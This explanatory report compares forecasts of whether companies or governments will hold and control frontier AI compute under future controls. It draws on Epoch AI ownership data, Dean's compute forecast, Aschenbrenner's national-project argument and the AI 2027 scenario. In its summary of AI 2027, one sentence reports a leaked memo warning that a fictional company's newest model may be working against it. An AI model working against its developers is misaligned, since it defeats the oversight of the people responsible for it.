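# Private and state operators of AI compute: competing forecasts under future controls

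## What counts as a compute operator, and who holds AI compute now

AI compute is the stock of specialized data-center chips that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Companies own most of it. Governments already restrict who may buy some of these chips, and proposals for stricter control include licensing, nationalization, bans and international treaties. Forecasters disagree about whether such controls would leave the compute with the companies that hold it today, with states, or with companies that take orders from states. They argue mostly about frontier compute, which developers use to build and run the most capable models. Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because forecasters measure different things, such as who holds the chips or who could have them switched off.

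Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts the counts into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal when a finished model is serving users. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

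The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations, it takes. Dividing that total by a cluster's speed in FLOP per second gives the length of the run. A cluster that performs 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second would need 500,000 seconds, a little under six days, to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak rate.

### Owner, operator, tenant and controlling authority

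Several organizations can have different roles in the same cluster. The owner is the organization the chips belong to. The operator runs the cluster. A tenant rents chips from an owner and uses them for its own work. The controlling authority has the power to start, stop or prevent a training run or deployment, and it may own no part of the data center. For example, at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, the data center developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them but, as far as Epoch AI knows, has no stake in the site.

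Elon Musk's AI company xAI once filled all of these roles at the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which it built, owned, ran and used. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) listed Colossus as the leading system in the world as of March 2025, with 200,000 AI chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. Then SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI, and in May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and a direct competitor of xAI, rented all of Colossus 1. The deal covered over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and left xAI to run its own models on a separate machine, Colossus 2.

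In May 2026, a deal transferred the use of Colossus 1, one of the largest clusters in the world, from one AI developer to another, while SpaceX kept ownership of the chips. Epoch AI credits rented compute to its owner, so under its method the cluster still belongs to SpaceX, whereas a count by tenant would assign it to the new developer. Both companies are private, so either method counts one private holder and no state holder.

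It is less clear who could order a model withdrawn. Anthropic can take a Claude model off those machines. SpaceX's prospectus, as summarized in Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*, leaves Anthropic the owner of its models and data. SpaceX can end the lease, but slowly. Its June prospectus would have allowed either side to give 90 days' notice from about August 2026. Anthropic's October filing moved the earliest notice to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for another, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, worked out from the two companies' documents. If the lease ended, Anthropic would lose a data center but not the model, since it gets much of its compute from Amazon and Google.

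A government with legal power over Anthropic could have the model withdrawn from all chips at once, including SpaceX's and Amazon's, without owning any of them. Colossus 1 therefore has a private owner, a private tenant and, if the government has such a power and is ready to use it, a state as controlling authority. Whether it counts as private or state compute depends on whether operators are classified by owner, tenant or controlling authority.

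The same separation occurs across borders. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a rule on rented compute that the US Commerce Department issued on November 16, 2026. Suppliers now need a license to ship chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. A cluster in Malaysia may therefore have a Malaysian owner and a Chinese tenant, while the Commerce Department decides whether it can receive more chips. This doesn't give the US government the power to halt a training run, but it does let it decide who gets to use compute that belongs to somebody else. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users get about a fifth of their AI compute by remote access.

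Most published counts of AI compute record only who owns or uses it. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) puts owners and operators in one category and leaves out tenants, to avoid counting a cluster twice. Epoch AI's table of large clusters has separate columns for owner, users and sector, but none for who could stop the work running on a cluster.

### How the private share grew

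Pilz and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI, assembled the best-known evidence on the private–state split. No complete list existed of the machines that can train large models, so they built a dataset from web searches, existing compilations of supercomputers, company announcements, and the systems behind well-known AI models. A machine qualified if it used AI chips, stood on one contiguous campus, and had, when it opened, at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time, so the threshold rose every year. They found 501 systems from the start of 2019 to February 2025 and another 225 from before 2019. They used 470 of these systems to calculate the split by sector.

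Epoch AI's table labels each system private, public or "public/private". The mixed label applies when a system has several owners from both sectors, or when a government has paid for more than 25% of a private project. The labels are based on ownership and funding, not on control over what a system runs. A state can have no say in how a cluster is used after paying for a third of it, or a great deal of say without paying anything. Small differences can also give similar-looking projects different labels. Among planned sites in the Gulf, the five-gigawatt campus that the Emirati company G42 is to build in Abu Dhabi with American partners is labelled "public/private", while DataVolt's 1.5-gigawatt project in Saudi Arabia's Neom development is labelled "private".

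Private companies held about 40% of the computing power in the sample in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The total computing power of public clusters still grew 1.8-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, but that of private clusters grew 2.7-fold. At those rates, private compute gains on public compute by a factor of 1.5 every year, and a split of 40 to 60 becomes 80 to 20 in about four and a half years. To win back its old share, a government would have to expand its computing power faster than the companies for years, or take over something they have built.

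These percentages are only as reliable as the sample, which covers an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the distribution is broadly representative, though they acknowledge that coverage varies between companies and sectors. Google hardly publicizes where it deploys its own chips, so the sample misses a great deal of private compute, whereas national laboratories tend to announce their machines and often enter them in public rankings. That would make the true private share higher than 80%. Any secret military cluster would also be missing, which would make the true private share lower. But it would have to be very large to change the share much, and the power supply for a machine on the scale of Colossus is hard to hide.

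### Who owns the chips

A newer dataset, Epoch AI's Chip Owners explorer, launched in April 2026, avoids the sampling problem by starting from sales. Epoch estimates how many leading AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then uses company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to divide them among buyers. The dataset covers far more of the world's compute than the supercomputer study but has less detail about each machine.

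Epoch AI calculated that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls them hyperscalers because of the size of their data centers. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Only some of this is frontier compute, since the hyperscalers also use their chips to rank advertisements and answer searches. They also rent many of them out. OpenAI owns very little hardware but probably used more compute at the end of 2025 than any other AI developer, as Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

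The dataset's China category covers buyers based in mainland China. They owned just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Epoch AI infers a buyer's location largely from the type of chip, because Nvidia and AMD made certain models to fit American export rules and sold them almost entirely to China, and nearly all of Huawei's AI chips stay there. This method does not distinguish between an internet company, a state-owned telecoms operator and a city government, and Epoch AI warns that the label does not imply government ownership. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, write that across the whole supply chain, neither a company's headquarters nor the place where it works is enough to establish government control.

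Estimates of China's share also vary with what they measure. Pilz and colleagues put it at 15% of the computing power in their sample. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. The 5% figure excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also excludes smuggled chips, for which Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of the world stock. None of these figures shows how much the Chinese state owns.

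Government holdings outside China are, if anything, harder to find. Most of them must be in the category Epoch AI calls "Other", which covers every buyer too small or too obscure to list separately. Much of this category probably belongs to neoclouds, younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. It also includes AMD's MI300A chips for scientific computing, some of which went to US national laboratories and are plainly state compute. What Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" brought in 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. Despite the name, Epoch AI describes it as a marketing term for projects that governments outside the United States champion and corporations generally own. When a government rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft, they count as the company's, so the government isn't listed as a holder in "Other" or any other category.

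A rough upper limit on states' share of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 is 22%. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the total, the world had about 20 million. SpaceX, through xAI, had about 550,000 of them (3%), and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 850,000 (4%). These two and the five hyperscalers, all American companies, owned about 78%. The 22% limit assumes that governments owned every chip in China and every chip left over in "Other". Their real share must be a good deal lower, because many neoclouds and private Chinese companies are in that remainder. The estimate leaves out chips from smaller makers and relies on medians with wide margins, so the limit could be off by several points, but hardly by enough to give states a majority.

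These figures are already becoming outdated. The published series ends with the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that pace held through 2026, the year's deliveries would total about one and a half times everything sold before it, and the 71% figure would describe less than half of the compute in existence at the end of the year. The hyperscalers' share may well have fallen since. Their share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell slightly in the quarter to January 2026, and Anthropic, which used to rent almost all its compute, has ordered $21 billion worth of Google's chips to own outright. But both changes move compute from some companies to others, and neither suggests a shift toward states.

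### Five views of what controls will do

Ownership data of this kind would eventually show if a government nationalized an AI company or built a very large cluster of its own, but not if it began to decide what runs on chips that companies still own. This is one reason people who agree on who holds AI compute now can make such different forecasts.

Some forecasters expect private companies to keep frontier compute and continue deciding what to train and release, within the rules that apply to them. Others expect governments to take it over, by nationalizing the leading companies or by running state-led projects in their place. An intermediate view is that companies will own the compute and governments will direct it through licenses, contracts and threats. Another forecast is that many governments besides those of the United States and China will run their own compute, at home or in partnership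 with foreign companies. A final view is that bans or treaties will make most frontier development illegal and leave only a few permitted operators, public or private.

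## The view that private companies will keep frontier compute

The simplest forecast is that frontier compute stays with the companies that have it now. A developer with a better model wins customers, their payments attract investors, and the developer spends the money from both on chips for the next model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about equally between research and serving users, so revenue from about half of its chips helped pay for the other half. A government laboratory has no such income, so it has to get its budget from a legislature and then buy chips in a market where companies have already placed very large orders.

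Anthropic is the extreme case. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its cloud computing reportedly cost $6.8 billion in all of 2025. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

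Estimates of total private investment differ because they cover different things. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion, some of it for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI counts spending on AI chips and data centers across the whole industry and expects it to reach an annual rate of almost $1 trillion in 2026, close to 1% of gross world product. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, after tripling its capacity in each of the previous two years. At Epoch AI's price, a government would need about $72 billion to match that capacity.

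Even a government with the money might have to wait for chips, because long-term contracts already commit much of the coming cloud capacity. The headline of The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* indicates their size. Google also designs its own chips, which made up almost 4 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents it had at the end of 2025. A government can get these chips only if Google agrees to sell or rent them.

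Companies are also building larger sites at a pace that would be hard for a public project to match. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held it. If a government took three years to build a site matching the current record and the trend continued, the record would by then be about 35 times higher. Hiring would also be difficult, because few public employers could match the enormous pay packages Meta offered top researchers in 2025.

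### The AI 2027 Compute Forecast

Dean (2025) quantified this kind of reasoning in *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean first estimated how much compute the world would have, then divided it among owners and again among users.

The world's stock of AI compute depends on how many chips factories make and how efficient those chips are. Dean expected efficiency to improve 1.35-fold a year and production to grow 1.65-fold, so the stock would grow about 2.25-fold a year. Production was limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, but lowered the rate to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. On these assumptions, the world's stock rises from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million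 at the end of 2027.

Dean divided the stock among owners by starting from announced spending. Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion for 2025. Dean assumed that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers, enough to buy about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at $23,000 each. The projections for 2027 rest more on judgment about which companies would have the revenue to keep building.

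| Owner | Share at end of 2024 | Projected share at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | about 16% | 18% |
| Meta | 12% | 9% |
| xAI | 2% | 9% |
| A leading AI developer with its own data centers | – | 6% |
| Rest of the United States | 18% | 9% |
| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 9% | 8% |
| Rest of the world | 9% | 5% |

Amazon's starting share is what remains after subtracting the other owners' shares. Dean calls the list of owners exhaustive, but it has no category for governments. National laboratories and other state clusters therefore fall under "rest of the US" or "rest of the world", which together shrink from 27% to 14%. Outside China, states could own at most 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, and only if the smaller companies in those two categories owned none. This limit follows from how Dean set up the forecast,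 which leaves out the possibility that a government might take over one of the named companies.

Dean projects that compute will be more concentrated among its users than among its owners. OpenAI's share of the world's compute rises from 5% to 20%, Anthropic's from 4% to 11%, xAI's from 2% to 12%, Meta's from 4% to 6%, and that of Google's AI developers from 6% to 16%. The five companies' combined share rises from 21% to 65%. The 65% may be a few points too high, because Dean assumes xAI uses only its own chips but gives it 12% of use and 9% of ownership. OpenAI's lead is an illustrative assumption.

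In Dean's forecast, the state has a role only in China. Dean expects the country's compute to move toward a single national AI effort, with 90% of it going to the development of advanced AI by the end of 2027. The table of owners still lists the chips under four internet companies. If the forecast came true, counting compute by owner would miss its largest change in state control.

### How the forecast compares with later estimates

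Dean forecast a world total of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which about 16 million were running, so the forecast was close. Dean's forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 now looks low. Epoch AI has not yet published a total for that date, but the stock will reach about 52 million if it grows 2.6-fold over the year, the most recent annual rate Epoch AI has published. Spending is also ahead of the forecast. Dean expected it to reach $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI expects nearly that rate in 2026.

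Dean's figures for individual owners were less accurate. Holdings at the end of 2024 plus projected purchases for 2025 come to about 4 million H100-equivalents for Google and 1.5 million for xAI. Epoch AI estimates 5 million for Google and 550,000 for xAI, so Dean's xAI figure is almost three times as high. Dean also overestimated the Chinese share, projecting that four Chinese companies would fall from 9% to 8% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI finds that all buyers in mainland China together owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

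These errors mostly concern which company owns the chips. The comparison supports Dean's estimates of growth and, to some extent, the prediction that large American companies would stay ahead. It can't show whether Dean was right about how compute would be divided between companies and states, because Dean didn't forecast that.

### What the leading developers use

Ownership figures don't show how much compute goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI's Chip Users explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates how much compute five American developers had available for research, training and serving their models. The latest figures are for December 2025.

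| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure has the best evidence. The company disclosed the power capacity of the data centers it uses, and Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases of computing time followed the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a very close figure of 1.64 million. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Anthropic's reported cloud spending, however, was only 42% of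 OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists several possible explanations for the difference between these ratios, including cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity, without settling on one. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how much of its compute goes to its frontier developers.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The five developers' share of the world's working compute depends on how long chips take to go into service after delivery. They had 38% of about 16 million running H100-equivalents if the delay is one quarter, or 51% of about 12 million if it is two. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably used less than half. The shorter delay also seems more likely because the cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025. OpenAI alone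 had between 10 and 15%, depending on the delay.

OpenAI's figure probably leaves out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI models for its own customers. Including them could raise the figure by up to about a quarter. But OpenAI had no operational control over those chips and couldn't have moved them to research, so it makes sense to leave them out of an estimate of what the company could use to build its next model.

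The low combined share supports the view that companies will keep frontier compute, because it leaves leading developers room to grow. They can expand for a few years by outbidding other tenants, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1, without waiting for chip production to catch up with demand. A government could in principle bid for the same chips, but it would be competing with companies that expect to earn back the cost, and the hourly price of a chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026.

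### Two extrapolations

Epoch AI calculated what would happen if this expansion continued. If Anthropic and OpenAI together use 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 41% after two and a half years and passes 80% shortly before the end of the fifth year.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the rates. If the world total grows 2.6-fold instead of threefold, the two companies reach 80% in a little over three years. Neither growth pattern can continue for long, because a share can't exceed 100%. At Epoch AI's original rates, the companies' share would reach that limit after about five and a half years, so well before then they would have to slow to the pace of the industry or make the industry grow faster. Epoch AI calls the calculation naive and uses it to show how soon the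 room for growth could run out.

The calculation is also about the developers that rent compute. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others could still own the chips, so all the compute would stay in private hands. This fits the view that companies will keep it, but a government would then have only two developers to take over or instruct.

In Epoch AI's data, public clusters grew 1.8-fold a year and private clusters 2.7-fold. If these rates held for five years from a starting split of 15% public and 80% private, with the other 5% in projects with mixed ownership, the public side would grow from 15 units to about 283 (15 × 1.8^5) and the private side from 80 to about 11,479 (80 × 2.7^5). The public share of the two combined would fall from 15.8% to 2.4%.

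Public compute still grows 19-fold over those five years, so a government could have far more chips than today, enough for a great deal of research, and still be a minor holder. To match the private sector in five years, public clusters would have to grow almost 3.8-fold every year. OpenAI's compute grew slightly faster than that in 2024 and 2025, so a single organization with private capital can grow that fast, at least for a while.

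Both rates come from Pilz and colleagues' partial sample, and compounding magnifies any error in them. If public clusters grew 2.2-fold a year, their share after five years would be about 6%. The data therefore support the direction of the trend much better than the 2.4% figure.

### What would break the trend

A fall in investment is the most obvious threat. According to Epoch AI, the five largest hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow or draw on reserves. Once the leading developers have used up the room for growth, sustaining a fourfold annual increase in compute would require total investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. However, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026)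 used Anthropic's expansion as a test case and judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

A slump would slow the companies' growth without transferring their chips to anyone else. If the growth of private compute fell from 2.7-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the public share would stop shrinking. It would rise only if private growth fell further while governments kept spending, or if governments bought data centers from struggling companies.

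Chip shortages would have a similar effect on total growth, but a less predictable effect on how compute is split between companies and governments. Dean expected the supply of silicon wafers to become the main limit after 2027, cutting annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold. Growth in new capacity may already be slowing, although Epoch AI finds that the evidence isn't statistically significant. In a shortage, companies would probably do best because they have the largest standing orders. A government could change this by ordering suppliers to serve it first, which would be a form of control.

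Neither extrapolation accounts for government controls, which could change the split much faster than a slump or a shortage. If a law froze private compute at its current level while public clusters kept growing 1.8-fold a year, the 15 to 80 ratio of public to private compute would become even in less than three years. A takeover would be faster. If the US government had nationalized Google at the end of 2025, it would have acquired about a quarter of the world's AI compute in one step. The growth rates don't indicate how likely such a decision is. The AI 2027 scenario does involve the US government in the leading company's work, but Dean's table of owners doesn't account for this.

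## The view that governments will take over frontier compute

Some forecasters expect governments to take over frontier compute instead of competing with the companies that own it. They argue that AI will become decisive for military power and that companies can't protect it from foreign spies. They think the state will have to take charge of the leading developers and the data centers they use once a rival comes close to catching up.

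Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in *IV. The Project*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems much smarter than people by 2030 and thought they would probably make the entire US arsenal obsolete soon afterwards. He argued that a lead of a few months could then decide a war, and that a chief executive who controlled such a system might be able to overthrow the government. He concluded that the US government would not leave this technology to a startup, just as it would not leave nuclear weapons to one.

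The argument about spies is that a finished model is easy to copy. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who steals the file has the model. Aschenbrenner doubted that a private company could protect the file from a determined intelligence service. Doing so would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, as well as guards for the data centers, and only a government can provide some of this. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national program would involve, Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer already.

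The last step of the argument is the weakest. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that AI will advance very quickly and become essential to military competition, but disputes that a state takeover follows. The United States already buys bombers and fighter jets from private companies, and intelligence agencies could help AI developers with security without owning them. Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for a takeover. As Aschenbrenner points out, companies help make the components but are not allowed to possess a completed weapon. Because that rule covers only the finished product, applying it to AI would put the most dangerous models under government control but could leave the chips with their present owners.

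### How Aschenbrenner's forecast stands

Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and in one passage gave late 2026 as the earliest date. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. In the forecast, the leading developers merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site, and the project builds a trillion-dollar cluster. Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalization possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the cloud companies.

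None of this had happened by early December 2026. The leading developers are still separate companies competing for customers and chips. According to The Cairo Review's mid-2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the United States was not close to formal nationalization, although officials were gaining influence over how companies release their models.

Aschenbrenner expected an alarming demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, to help push the government into action. A milder demonstration came in 2026, when Anthropic decided that its Mythos model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. The government sought early access to such models and temporarily restricted a public version of Mythos, but it didn't take over Anthropic. This counts somewhat against the forecast. The Cairo Review names developments that could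 still bring a takeover closer, including military dependence on private models, a major training run that officials learn about too late, and a Chinese breakthrough.

It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since it has two years left to run. Aschenbrenner also expected the government to act late and then very fast, as it did in early 2020, when Congress went within weeks from near-indifference about Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP. The forecast's vagueness is a bigger problem. If a joint venture under defense contracts would count as a government project, it's hard to say how large the contracts must be. A merger of the leading developers, or a state-run site for frontier training, would be a much clearer test.

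### An official proposal and a fictional scenario

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the top recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, so suppliers would treat them as a national priority. As written, these measures are less drastic than the program's name suggests, because they would make the government a very large customer and companies could go on owning the chips.

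*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that is a few months ahead of its competitors. In February 2027 the company shows the government a powerful new model. Officials discuss nationalizing OpenBrain, but the president's advisers warn that this would destroy the company's ability to produce such valuable advances, and the president settles for stricter security requirements. The requirements come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model's weights. The White House then adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team.

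By August the White House has a contingency plan to seize the data centers of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. In October someone leaks an internal memo warning that the company's newest model may be working against it. The government responds by setting up a joint committee with OpenBrain's managers to oversee the company. The government also considers replacing the chief executive but backs down after employees protest.

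When the scenario splits into two endings, the US government has a say over the leading developer but has seized no chips. The American half of the story therefore supports a forecast of shared control better than one of state ownership. The scenario is also a single detailed story rather than a probability estimate. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI when they published it, but their median dates were somewhat later.

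### China's companies and the Chinese state

In the scenario, the government that takes over compute is China's. In mid-2026, when the country has about 12% of the world's AI compute, its leader starts to nationalize AI research. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by one company, DeepCent, and more than 80% of China's new chips go to a special zone at a nuclear power plant. By August 2027, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute.

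Mid-2026 has passed, and Beijing has not done this. The Cairo Review describes Beijing's policy as steering. Officials can influence a private AI company through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing, Communist Party channels and the allocation of compute. The agency that supervises companies owned by the central government is urging them to invest more in compute. The current five-year plan provides for government leasing of compute and for a national system to monitor and dispatch it, which could let officials influence what runs on clusters the state doesn't own.

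Beijing has so many other ways to influence companies that it has less reason to seize one outright. A nationalized developer might also lose its best researchers and slow down. The Cairo Review expects harsher measures only in extreme conditions, such as a war over Taiwan, proof that an American developer has reached a dangerous new capability, or a Chinese company that has become indispensable and resists guidance. Even then, in its forecast, officials would probably start with tighter licensing and control over who gets compute.

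Some evidence suggests a broader shift toward state companies in China. According to the USCC, their share of the market value of the country's 100 largest listed firms rose to 54% between 2021 and 2024, while the share of private firms fell to 33%. But these figures cover the whole economy, and the state's share of AI compute could be quite different.

Neither Dean nor Epoch AI separates China's state firms from its private ones, so their figures don't show how much compute the state already has. The figures can still be used to estimate how much Beijing could gain by combining all the compute in the country.

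A Chinese national project would gain less compute than the scenario suggests. Epoch AI estimates that mainland buyers had just over 5% of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or a little more than 1 million. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips gives about 1.7 million. A national project with all these chips would have had about as much compute as OpenAI alone was using.

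The scenario's 12% is higher partly because it measures the compute Chinese companies use, including chips abroad. Dean estimated that they used 14% of the world's compute at the end of 2024. Chips owned by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu accounted for 9 percentage points of that, and the remainder came from the "rest of the world" category, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore. Some of those chips may have been smuggled into China. Beijing could order a Chinese company to use rented chips for a national project, but it couldn't seize a data center in Malaysia, and the owner could end the lease.

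### Public ownership after a market collapse

A government might also acquire AI companies because they fail. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, written in August as Nvidia's and SpaceX's share prices were falling, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the two developers may never make a lasting profit. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while competitors only slightly behind give similar models away. If investors lose faith, Schneier and Sanders want the government to nationalize the companies so that the public doesn't lose useful products and skilled research teams.

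They would divide each company in two. The research and product teams would become national laboratories under the oversight of Congress. The computing operations would become public utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Staff would receive civil-service pay, and the government would not bail out investors.

The collapse hasn't happened. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026) reports that Anthropic priced its initial public offering, the largest on record, at $81.3 billion on November 18, 2026. Schneier and Sanders could still turn out to be right, since a successful share sale doesn't prove that the business will be profitable. But their proposal depends on a collapse that investors were betting heavily against three months after they made it.

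Nationalizing the two developers would also bring the state less compute than the term suggests. Both mostly rent their chips, so the government would get their models, staff and contracts, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other owners kept most of the hardware. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If the government took on Anthropic's obligations along with its assets, it would owe more than $400 billion.

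A deep slump might solve this problem by making chips cheap, since cloud companies with idle data centers would have reason to sell them. But Schneier and Sanders want the government to limit training according to its cost and public benefit, rather than continue the race for larger models. The state could therefore end up running the leading developers with less compute than the companies use today.

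Others propose different terms. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the AI companies without waiting for a crash and to pay their owners nothing. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, as a model for public involvement in compute. The TVA grew out of a dam and factories that the government began building during the First World War. Henry Ford offered in 1921 to buy the factories and lease the dam, but Congress refused. The TVA is a good precedent for a state that builds its own data centers, but not for a takeover, because the government already owned the dam and factories.

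President Trump has discussed government stakes in AI companies, a much more modest step than taking over their compute. Asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a stake of 5%, which would give the government no control over compute.

### Whether a government could pay and build

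Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of what a national project could achieve. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) considered a project started by the US government that pools private companies' compute and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They assumed ample political support and estimated how large a training run would be physically possible by the end of 2027, but didn't predict that such a project would happen.

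Berg and Ho calculated the answer in two ways, starting with the budget. At the Apollo rate, the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside 20% for costs other than hardware and assumed that each dollar would buy 1.3 times as much computing speed each year as the year before. The total, 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion, is equivalent to about $780 billion spent on chips at 2025 prices. At 2.2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per dollar, the cluster would have a speed of 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second, or very roughly 17 million H100s. If it ran for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed, and 8-bit arithmetic doubled the output, the run would total about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

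In their other calculation, Berg and Ho projected Nvidia's sales to American companies and assumed that the project would get most of those chips. This gave 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of 3 × 10^29 FLOP. They settled on 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and about 500 times the compute used for the largest training run known in mid-2025.

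Private spending has since grown so much that even an Apollo-sized program looks modest:

| Spending | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as a share of today's GDP (0.4%) | $122 billion |
| Federal research and development | $200 billion |
| Apollo program at its peak, as a share of today's GDP (0.8%) | $244 billion |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, 2026 | nearly $700 billion |
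| Whole industry's spending on AI chips and data centers, rate expected in 2026 | almost $1 trillion |

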